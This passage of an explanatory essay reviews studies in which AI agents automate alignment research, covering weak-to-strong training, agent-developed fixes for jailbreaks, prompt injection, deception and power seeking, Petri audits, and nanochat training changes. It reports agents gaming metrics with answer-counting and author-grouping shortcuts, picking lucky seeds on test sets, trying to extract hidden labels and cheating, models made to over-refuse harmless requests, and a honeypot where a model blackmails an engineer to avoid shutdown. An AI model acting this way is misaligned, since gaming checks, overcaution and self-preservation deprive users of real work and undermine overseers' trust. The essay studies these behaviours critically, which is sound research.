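which is a probability of 79%. The method therefore changes the label from B to A. If the student gives A only 52%, the same calculation results in a probability of 32%, compared with 30% from the teacher's label alone. The label stays as it was.

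Something like the second case apparently happened with Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues report that the margins on the production data were too weak to meaningfully correct the teacher's labels. Weak margins also explain why the method had almost no effect here, whereas it made results worse on coding. An unsure student leaves the labels unchanged, so it doesn't damage them the way a confident but often wrong student does.

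Wen and colleagues suspect that they got this result because they elicited the preferences badly, not because the method is fundamentally limited. They had only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. They could have let it reason before choosing, or calculated the probability it assigned to each full answer.

This is plausible, since a model may have a clear preference that it can't express in one token. The margins could also have been small because the answers in the production data were close in quality, and then asking differently might not help much. Measuring the accuracy of the margins as well as their size would help separate these explanations, as would asking the same single-token question about pairs in which one answer is obviously better.

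Better elicitation would also raise a problem under the study's transfer rule, because letting the model reason before it answers would replace the first step of EM Posterior. That looks more like a change to the method than a new hyperparameter. If the revised version worked, it would show that the general idea of correcting labels with the student's preferences transfers to Sonnet 4, but not that the agents' original method does.

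The 0.5-point gain is also difficult to compare with the earlier results because it isn't a PGR. It corresponds to a PGR of 0.05 if the gap between the teacher and the ceiling was 10 points, but 0.5 if the gap was only 1 point. The gain also comes from the best configuration Wen and colleagues tried, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. How much a null result like this can show depends on the smallest effect the test could have detected, which a later section discusses.

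Another difficulty is that the model, the dataset and the training system all changed at once. Running EM Posterior with the Qwen models on the production data would show whether the dataset was responsible. Running it with Sonnet 4 on the original chat data would show whether the model or the training system was responsible.

Wen and colleagues warn more generally that ideas that work on small models might not work on large ones. Conversely, ideas involving reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in-context learning (giving the model examples in its prompt) mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that optimizes only for results on small models will discard these ideas.

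### Why out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit opportunities unique to the models and datasets they are given. On the maths task, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer.

Suppose the dataset contains six proposed solutions to a problem, of which four give the answer 42, one gives 17 and one gives 36. A program can mark the four as correct and the other two as incorrect without doing any maths. If the most common answer is right for most problems, the program will get a high PGR, because PGR measures only the accuracy of the final predictions.

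An out-of-distribution test can't expose a shortcut that both datasets share, such as review length in the hotel example. Wen and colleagues report that the high-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the maths and coding datasets also did well on the out-of-distribution test sets. The maths sets contained new competition problems from a different source, but choosing the most common answer still worked because that answer was still usually right.

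The coding task had a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues had several language models write the programs so that a method couldn't exploit the style of just one, and they balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty. But an agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct programs. The out-of-distribution set had harder problems, but that doesn't prevent this shortcut from working if the same models wrote the solutions and the better models were still correct more often.

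In another case, an agent wrote tests for the programs and ran them to see which were correct. This doesn't address the research question, which is how to train a model when the supervisor can't reliably check its work. Trying the method on new programs wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would transfer to almost any coding dataset, so someone has to read the method to notice. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

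Moving a method from chat to maths tests for shortcuts much better than moving it from easier to harder maths. A comparison between two chat answers usually has no set of final answers to count, so hill-climbing on chat couldn't have rewarded an agent for counting them. Nobody could add answer-counting later either, because changing the method was not allowed. Deliberate use of the most common answer is therefore unlikely to explain the best method's score of 0.94 on maths, though a method could still respond to a pattern that nobody intended it to use.

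A tester could also check directly what a method depends on by scrambling the teacher's labels and replacing the student with an untrained network. A legitimate method should then fail, but counting answers or running the programs would still work. Scrambling the labels alone isn't enough, because a legitimate method may rely mostly on the student's own knowledge.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the study as an example of agents optimizing alignment metrics. They expect that, at this stage of automation, humans will still have to judge how results generalize beyond the experiment and whether an agent has improved the metric without improving what it is supposed to measure. They also argue that optimizing agents for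 human approval concentrates their errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The tricks found so far are easy to understand in hindsight, but Wen and colleagues may have missed others, including on the chat dataset, which they chose for hill-climbing because it seemed resistant to such tricks.

### Choosing the best seed on the test set

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and a separate test set to measure the final version. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that letting agents score their methods an unlimited number of times essentially turned the test set into a validation set. This included the out-of-distribution half, since the agents received scores on that too. Some agents also tried to obtain the hidden labels through the scoring system.

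In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the highest-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. If a method's PGR is normally distributed across seeds with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 seeds will score about 0.59 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.63, even though the method hasn't changed.

Part of this gain may be real, because some seeds produce better models. The rest is luck on those test questions and will disappear on new ones. Someone who uses the selected model still benefits from the real part, but the relevant figure for using the method on a different model is 0.50, because the lucky seed can't be reused there.

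Training the next generation on the selected model makes the problem worse. The agent chose that model because its predictions matched the hidden labels unusually well, so information about the test set enters training even if the agent never sees a label.

It is unclear how much this kind of selection contributed to the score of 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on maths, a task the agents hadn't tuned it on, which suggests that most of the 0.97 came from the method itself. The most direct test would be to run the method with new seeds on chat comparisons that the server had never scored, but the study doesn't include one.

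Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. The researchers therefore recommend letting agents develop methods on several datasets from different domains, then testing the methods on new ones. This requires more data, since any dataset the agents use for hill-climbing can't be used for the final test.

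Burns and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023, because they checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. But they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks throughout the project, so they could test the same methods on a new model and new tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up to the Anthropic study from August, also tested methods on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

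## Fixes for alignment failures tested on hidden benchmarks and larger models

The agents in Anthropic's April study developed their training methods on a single chat dataset, and the methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents several benchmarks to improve on at once and kept one more hidden from them. They then tested the leading methods in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods passed almost all of these tests, though some of the tests provide much stronger evidence than others.

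The methods were meant to reduce alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as lying about something it knows. Chen and colleagues later changed the paper's title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title fits the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

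### Ten failures in five small models

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
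| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
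| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

The five target models, which are the ones the agents train, have between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues paired a model with a failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that failure. A score above 0.9 leaves little to fix, and one near zero may mean the model can't do the task at all. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 examples that could be scored separately, and the average was about 200. Among the eligible models, the researchers picked the one with the most room to improve.

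This is a sensible way to choose models for developing a fix, but the results are from models in which the failure was severe. Choosing the models with the lowest scores also makes the improvements look slightly larger than they are, because some of those scores will have been low by chance.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and used it to train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agents tried 44 methods for reward hacking and between 151 and 221 for each of the other failures.

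The rules banned benchmark data and answers copied from a stronger model, and a monitoring agent read the code for each method before it ran. The ban on copying matters for transfer because a method that relies on imitating a stronger model can't work on the strongest one. About three quarters of the methods took training data from the target model's own outputs. These methods should be fairly easy to rerun on other models, since the same program can generate new data from each one.

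*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reproduces the agents' description of their best method for deception. Gemma-2-2B knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but may say otherwise if the user offers a tip for a more welcome answer or asks it to continue a passage that names Sydney. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Ask the model neutral questions and record its answers.
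2. Train it to give the same answers when the user applies pressure.
3. Insert a false statement into a prompt, and train the model to correct the statement before giving its own answer.
4. Insert the true statement into an otherwise identical prompt, and train the model to accept it and continue.
5. Include examples in which the model must follow a harmless instruction about formatting.

Without the fourth step, the model could learn to contradict whatever the user says. That would reduce deception on a benchmark full of false statements and make the model worse almost everywhere else.

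### Why one unchanged benchmark makes the score zero

The agents had three to five hill-climbing benchmarks for each failure. They knew the benchmarks' names and received scores on them, but never saw the test questions. The benchmarks were more varied for some failures than for others. Those for jailbreaks covered three kinds of attack: a string of characters added to the request, a role-playing persona, and a reworded version of the request. The three for deception all came from different parts of a single benchmark, MASK.

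For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculated the closed fraction,

closed(b) = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. This resembles the performance gap recovered from the April study, but the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score of a model trained on correct labels. The overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for n benchmarks is the n-th root of their product.

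Take an invented method that improves two benchmarks and leaves a third unchanged:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Trained model | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 ÷ 0.30 = 0 |

The ordinary average is 0.33. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.60 × 0.40 × 0, which is zero no matter how well the method does on A and B. An agent therefore can't get a high score with a method that works on only one or two benchmarks.

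The disadvantage is that small changes near the baseline have a very large effect on the geometric mean. If the score on C rises from 0.70 to 0.73, its closed fraction is 0.10 and the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.29. Three points is about one standard error on a test with 200 questions, so a method that does nothing for C could score 0.29 instead of 0 by chance.

The geometric mean can also hide large differences between benchmarks. The best sycophancy method scored 26.4% overall, but it closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33.3% on one called ELEPHANT. It must therefore have closed about 8% on the remaining benchmark, since 0.264³ ÷ (0.677 × 0.333) ≈ 0.08.

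### Choosing the hidden benchmark

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the hill-climbing benchmarks but come from a different distribution, meaning a different domain or new scenarios.

They explain the first criterion with two kinds of deception. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because somebody has told it to. A fix for the first won't necessarily work on the second, and the researchers wanted to know whether a fix generalized, rather than whether it also solved a different problem. This is reasonable, but it means a method can pass the deception test by reducing lying under pressure in a new setting, even if it does nothing about lying on instruction.

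The second criterion allows three kinds of change.

- **Scenario:** the questions come from a separate part of the same benchmark. For power seeking, the agents hill-climbed on some of the text-adventure games in a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, and the held-out test used other games.
- **Domain:** the questions come from a different dataset or subject. For hallucination, the held-out benchmark asks whether a summary is consistent with its source.
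- **Format:** the task itself has a different form. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark, InjecAgent, has the model use tools, and the malicious instructions arrive in a tool's output.

The held-out tests for power seeking and privacy change only the scenario, because they are drawn from benchmarks that the agents also used to improve their fixes. The tests for prompt injection and social bias change both the domain and the format, so passing them is better evidence that a fix generalizes.

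The agents had no permission to read the held-out data, which was stored in a separate user account. The held-out benchmarks are public, however, so Claude's training data may well have included them. The agents couldn't target these benchmarks because they didn't know which ones were in use, but they could still imitate the benchmarks on their list. In 10 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent had tried to build training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of those methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

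### Petri

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses AI agents to explore how a target model behaves in realistic conversations, then analyses the transcripts automatically. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, which uses the same questions for every model, Petri has an auditor that can invent a situation and respond to what the target says.

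Chen and colleagues gave the auditor a short brief for each failure. For jailbreaks, the auditor had to make one clearly harmful request and invent a disguise for it, such as fiction or an order from someone in authority. A judge then scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 was a clear refusal and 8 to 10 meant concrete help with the request. The audits lasted one, three or five turns.

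Because the auditor invents the scenarios, the audits share no scenarios or format with the benchmarks. But they target the same mechanism, so Petri as used here is not a general check for bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and it may have blind spots that affect both roles. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic for this reason. Models with 2 billion parameters are probably less likely to notice a test than large ones.

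### Results on new benchmarks and larger models

The second column shows the best overall score on the hill-climbing benchmarks. The last shows the larger model on which Chen and colleagues retested the selected method.

| Failure | Gap closed | Change in held-out benchmark | Larger model (size ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Domain | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |
| Deception | 82% | Domain | Gemma-2-9B (4.5×) |
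| Prompt injection | 79% | Domain and format | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Domain | Olmo-3-7B (1.8×) |
| Social bias | 60% | Domain and format | Phi-4 14B (2×) |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Scenario | Phi-4 14B (3.7×) |
| Power seeking | 41% | Scenario | Phi-4 14B (4.7×) |
| Hallucination | 40% | Domain | Llama-3.1-8B (2.7×) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Domain | Phi-4 14B (2×) |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Domain | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |

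On the held-out benchmark, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues report that the improvements persisted on the larger models. In Petri audits, the selected methods beat the untrained target models for "almost every" failure and number of turns, but the text doesn't list the exceptions. The larger models' audit scores stayed "at or below the baseline", so some may not have improved.

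For four of the ten failures (jailbreaks, social bias, power seeking and concealing uncertainty), the larger model comes from a different family than the smaller one. A success there is more impressive because the method worked despite changes in architecture and training data as well as size. For the other six, the two models are closely related, so the test is mostly about size.

The headline figure of 4.7 times is the largest increase in model size, and for six of the ten failures the larger model was at most twice the size of the original. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. The results therefore support using these methods on somewhat larger models, but provide little evidence about whether the methods would work on a commercial model many times bigger.

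A fix also has to leave the model's other abilities intact. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced scores on three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths) and IFEval (following instructions). Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the evaluator could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all ten, even though some of the methods share a target model.

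Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary of the study that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The later version of the paper says the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities, which is more accurate. Anyone who applies one of these methods to a new model should measure instruction-following again, preferably with more questions.

### High benchmark scores and audit scores

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods further down the leaderboard. They audited each method 100 times with three-turn conversations, and lower scores mean safer behavior.

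| | Untrained model | 1st percentile | 10th percentile | Around the median | Selected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The best methods for these two failures had similar benchmark scores, 82% and 79%, but their results under Petri differed greatly. If 1 is a perfect audit score, the selected method for prompt injection closed (8.7 − 2.1) ÷ (8.7 − 1) = 86% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The method for deception closed only (7.5 − 5.7) ÷ (7.5 − 1) = 28%. Both methods reduced the failure in the audit, but the deception method removed much less of the problem in conversations than the four fifths its benchmark score might suggest.

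One possible reason is that all the hill-climbing benchmarks for deception came from MASK, while those for prompt injection came from two sources. Two failures are too few to test this explanation, and the judge may also use its scale differently for the two kinds of behaviour.

The median method on the leaderboard already achieved most of the improvement under Petri, and for deception the selected method did no better than the median one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not be able to produce further generalization, that small models may already be about as safe as this training can make them, or that the audit scores may still be improving too slowly to detect. They don't choose between these explanations because they tested only four methods for each failure.

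The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive score on the benchmarks but did significantly worse than no training under Petri, so a small positive benchmark score is not enough to show that a method makes a model safer.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues reran the search for two failures and accepted only methods that a judge considered sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, the best novel method scored higher than the ordinary one on the hill-climbing benchmarks (34% against 23%) but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, both methods scored 41% on the benchmarks, but the novel one was far safer under Petri. The benchmark score is useful for finding methods that work, but this experiment also suggests that it is a poor guide to which of them will transfer best.

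### Hill-climbing on a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt injection benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. They then scored the team's best method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (used for hill-climbing) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
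| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The method made the model worse on one Tensor Trust benchmark and had almost no effect on the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that what the agents found was specific to one benchmark and didn't address the failure itself.

However, the method did almost as well on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, as on the benchmark the agents had optimized. If the researchers had tested the method only on InjecAgent, they would have thought that it generalized very well. A method can therefore do well on one held-out benchmark, even one with a different domain and format, and still fail on others. The geometric mean over the full hill-climbing set would have been zero, so the main study's scoring would have revealed the problem before the held-out test.

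The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each worked to improve the model's score on one benchmark, either HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On three benchmarks that the team hadn't used, each team's winning method changed the model's score by less than 0.03 on average, raising one score and lowering the other two.

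Agents working on a single jailbreak benchmark could also improve their scores by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The evaluator rejected methods that caused too many refusals. On StrongREJECT, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

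Excessive refusal is another shortcut that an out-of-distribution test alone can't expose. A model that refuses everything will do very well on any benchmark made up only of harmful requests, however much they differ from the original ones. The tester has to include harmless requests to see the problem.

Chen and colleagues recommend hill-climbing on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which single benchmark would produce a method that generalizes. The two experiments support this advice for prompt injection and jailbreaks, but they don't show how many benchmarks are enough or how different they need to be.

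### The held-out benchmark was also a validation set

The same data can serve as a validation set or a test set, depending on how researchers use the results. Chen and colleagues used each held-out benchmark as both.

For each failure, they first used the held-out benchmark to score the method at the top of the leaderboard. The benchmark had not been used to rank the methods, so this was a true test, and all ten methods passed. Then, from the leading methods for each failure, they chose the one with the highest held-out score for the Petri audits and the larger models. As they point out, the held-out benchmark served as a validation set for that choice, and Petri was the test.

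| Result | Did this test help to select the method? |
|---|---|
| Top method on the held-out benchmark | No |
| Selected method on the held-out benchmark | Yes |
| Selected method on the held-out benchmark, larger model | Partly: the model is new, but the benchmark isn't |
| Selected method under Petri, either model | No |

Suppose three methods would each score 0.60 given unlimited held-out questions. With only 200 questions, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 0.63 on average. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring method and reports that score will therefore overestimate the method by about three points on average. Picking the best of about 150 methods on the hill-climbing benchmarks is a much bigger problem, which a later section discusses.

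The larger-model results are harder to classify. Any advantage from a lucky seed on the small model disappears on a larger one. But the method may also suit peculiarities of the held-out benchmark, and that advantage can remain when the larger model is tested on the same benchmark. The Petri audit of the larger models is the study's cleanest evidence of transfer, because it uses new models and new scenarios, neither of which influenced the choice of method.

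This structure clearly improves on the April study, in which the agents could request scores on the out-of-distribution data without limit. However, it works only once, because if the researchers responded to a poor Petri result by selecting another method, Petri would become a validation set too and they would need a new test.

### When the audit is also the target

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved after some initial alignment training but before most of the alignment training Anthropic normally provides. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. According to Anthropic, the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

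Sonnet 5 developed its training data on Opus 4.8 itself, so this result is not evidence that methods developed on small models work on a very large one. Sonnet 5 also received a Petri score for each attempt, and the 65% is the highest of those scores. The main study used Petri to test the methods, but here Sonnet 5 optimized for the Petri score. The result shows that an agent can improve a commercial-scale model's score on an audit when it optimizes for that audit.

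The researchers could turn this into a transfer test by keeping the winning set of about 2,400 examples unchanged and evaluating the trained model with audits whose scores Sonnet 5 had never received. They could also train a different model on the same examples.

For the same reason, it is worth being cautious about Anthropic's claim that this approach was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training. The comparison depends on the two achieving nearly the same thing, and the only evidence for that is the audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for. Production training also has to address many other problems.

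*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes two similar runs with larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, as measured by Petri. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B. These runs show that the search works on larger models, but the agents optimized for each model directly, so the runs don't show that a method transfers from one model to another.

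The geometric mean over all ten behaviours would have been zero if even one hadn't improved. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved, and multiplied it by the share that improved. For the invented method with closed fractions of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, this gives ⅔ × √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.33.

The agents' winning methods only just stayed within the limit on refusing harmless requests. The evaluator rejected a method if the lower end of the confidence interval for its refusal score was above a fixed limit. For the winners, the lower end was 1.024 against a limit of 1.024 on the 32-billion-parameter model, and 1.004 against 1.005 on the 72-billion-parameter model. When many methods are close to a limit, the ones that pass tend to be those whose measured refusal score was low by chance, so the winners may refuse harmless requests slightly more often than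 their scores suggest.

### Training too close to the evaluation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Anthropic study, examined what can happen when training closely resembles an evaluation. It used honeypot evaluations, which place a model in a fictional situation where it has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

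The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced average misbehaviour on three honeypot evaluations from 22% to 15%. Training on responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%. Increasing the training data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

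This kind of training almost eliminated misalignment on the honeypots but didn't reduce it on held-out automated audits covering a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the evaluation worse at detecting a problem that is still there.

They got better results with training data that looked much less like the evaluation. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Just 3 million tokens of this data improved the honeypot results as much as 85 million tokens of situations similar to the evaluation had, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the misbehaviour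 rate was 19%.

These results are a reason for caution about the two failures in the August study whose held-out benchmarks changed only the scenario. For power seeking, a method could improve behaviour in MACHIAVELLI games but have little effect elsewhere, and it would still pass the test, which uses other MACHIAVELLI games. The Petri audits make this less likely because they use unrelated scenarios. But each audit covers only the failure that the agents were trying to fix, so it would miss side effects on other behaviours. Kutasov and colleagues did look for other kinds of misbehaviour. In the joint run on GLM-4-32B, 135 of 340 submissions made the model more willing to provide harmful help, although nearly all of the declines on any behaviour were too small to be significant.

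Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and Petri are only proxies for how a model behaves in actual use. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often use such training to improve skills like coding, and it could undo a fix that took only half an hour to train.

Kutasov and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence that a fix can survive further training. They trained a small Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on high-quality examples of good behaviour, and the benefits persisted after reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning tasks were designed to make the model less harmful, which is the easiest case. A fix for reward hacking might not last if the next stage of training rewards the model for passing software tests by any means available.

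## Training changes found on a small language model and applied to a larger one

Chen and colleagues tested whether their agents' fixes still worked on larger models. Researchers who study pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, routinely rely on this kind of transfer. They test changes on small models because full-size training runs cost too much to repeat, so a change that helps only the small model is of no use to them.

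In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days changing the training code for a 12-layer model. He then trained a 24-layer model with the changes the agent had kept. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

### How the agent searched

Karpathy published a version of his system as *autoresearch* (2026). The agent repeats four steps:

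1. Edit the file that contains the model, the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights) and the training loop.
2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure the validation loss in bits per byte, which is how many bits it takes on average to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise discard it.

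The agent can't change the data preparation or the evaluation. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

For the March experiment, Karpathy used a private version of the system with nanochat, his code for training small chatbots from scratch. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) describes several. One added a missing multiplier to the attention calculation, without which the model spread its attention too thinly. Another added regularization, which discourages overfitting, to a set of embeddings that had none. The agent also loosened a limit on how much earlier text some layers could use, and adjusted the optimizer's settings and the initial weights.

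### The test on 24 layers

Karpathy recorded the result in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where Run 4 is the previous record and Run 5 includes the agent's changes. Both runs used the same dataset, code base and type of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations.

| | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
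| Average CORE score | 0.2571 (7 runs) | 0.2690 (5 runs) |
| Validation loss (bits per byte) | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |

Most of the 11% saving came from using less text. If the number of parameters and the training speed stayed the same, cutting the tokens per parameter from 9.5 to 8.7 would reduce the time to about 1.85 hours. The remaining three minutes would come from processing each token slightly faster.

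The CORE scores are noisy. Karpathy trained the Run 4 model seven times with the same command, and three of the seven models scored below GPT-2, so Run 4's 2.02-hour record only just qualified. Run 5's average score is about 0.012 higher. That is roughly four standard errors if its five runs varied as much as those seven, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Run 5 scored so far above GPT-2 on CORE that Karpathy could have shortened the training further. He went no lower than 8.7 tokens per parameter because he also wanted the validation loss to stay below Run 4's. The 11% is in effect the time saved in reaching the same validation loss, and the time saved in reaching GPT-2's CORE score would probably be larger. The agent had selected its changes by validation loss, so the higher CORE score is also some evidence that they transfer to a different measure.

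The leaderboard doesn't give a corresponding speed-up for the 12-layer model, so it shows that the changes helped at both sizes, but not whether their effect shrank as the model grew. Training models with 16 and 20 layers, with and without the changes, would show how the effect varies with size. This would help anyone hoping to apply the changes to a model much larger than GPT-2.

### One measurement for twenty changes

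The agent measured each change separately on the 12-layer model, always on top of the changes it had already kept. For the 24-layer model, the leaderboard gives results only for the changes combined. Schmid nevertheless writes that all the improvements transferred, and the blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (gu-log, 2026) says that their effects were additive.

The leaderboard result can't support either claim about individual changes. The twenty changes together saved about 13 minutes. The total would be the same if fifteen of them each saved 1.2 minutes and the other five each added one minute, and removing those five would then make training even faster.

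A leave-one-out test, which removes one change at a time and retrains the model, could find any harmful changes. Testing twenty changes with five runs each would cost Karpathy around $4,300, at about $24 an hour for the machine. Validation loss would be a better measure than CORE for this test because it is less noisy, and a single change probably has a small effect.

A few of the twenty changes may not help even the 12-layer model. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps those that lower the loss on one validation set will keep some by luck, a problem discussed in a later section. In one of Karpathy's public sessions, a change to the learning rate's warmup period did not reproduce an earlier benefit.

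A later record may come closer to testing individual changes. The blog of Apidog, a software company, lists a Run 6 of 1.65 hours and credits autoresearch with improvements to only two components, called smear and backout. People who compete to train a small GPT model as fast as possible were already using both. A write-up from that contest, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, warns that not every improvement will generalize to larger scales and ranks the changes by how widely the writer expects them to apply. A research agent could make similar predictions before anyone trains the larger model, and the leave-one-out results would show how accurate they were.

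Whether a change helps also depends on the code base. Developers whose code already has a particular multiplier, for example, should expect no gain from adding it. More generally, gains are easier to find in code that nobody has tuned well. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a team of agents with the single autoresearch agent on the small public model. When both started from a version that the team had already improved over 50 experiments, the single agent found nothing worth keeping in 100 attempts, while the team found seven more improvements in 93. This comparison shows how well the two systems search, but not whether the changes they find would help a larger model.

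### Settings that shift with scale

nanochat's own history includes a setting that failed to transfer. The batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. Karpathy had tuned it to about 0.5 million tokens on the 12-layer model, but in February 2026 he found that a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. Doubling it helped to cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours.

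For a fixed amount of text, a larger batch means fewer updates, each based on a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights. A larger model usually trains on more text, so it can use larger batches and still make enough updates. Lingle's *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size* cites several studies that found that the best batch size and learning rate follow power laws in the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

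A guide to nanochat hosted by Mintlify gives the rule for batch size as

B = 524,288 × (D ÷ D₁₂)^0.383,

where D is the number of training tokens for the new model and D₁₂ is the number for the 12-layer model. According to the model page *d12_optimized_286m_seed1*, nanochat counts 110 million parameters in a 12-layer model when it decides how much text to use. The same way of counting gives about 730 million for 24 layers. At equal tokens per parameter, the larger model trains on 6.6 times as much text, and 6.6^0.383 is about 2.1. The best batch is therefore about 1.1 million tokens, close to what Karpathy found by experiment for 26 layers.

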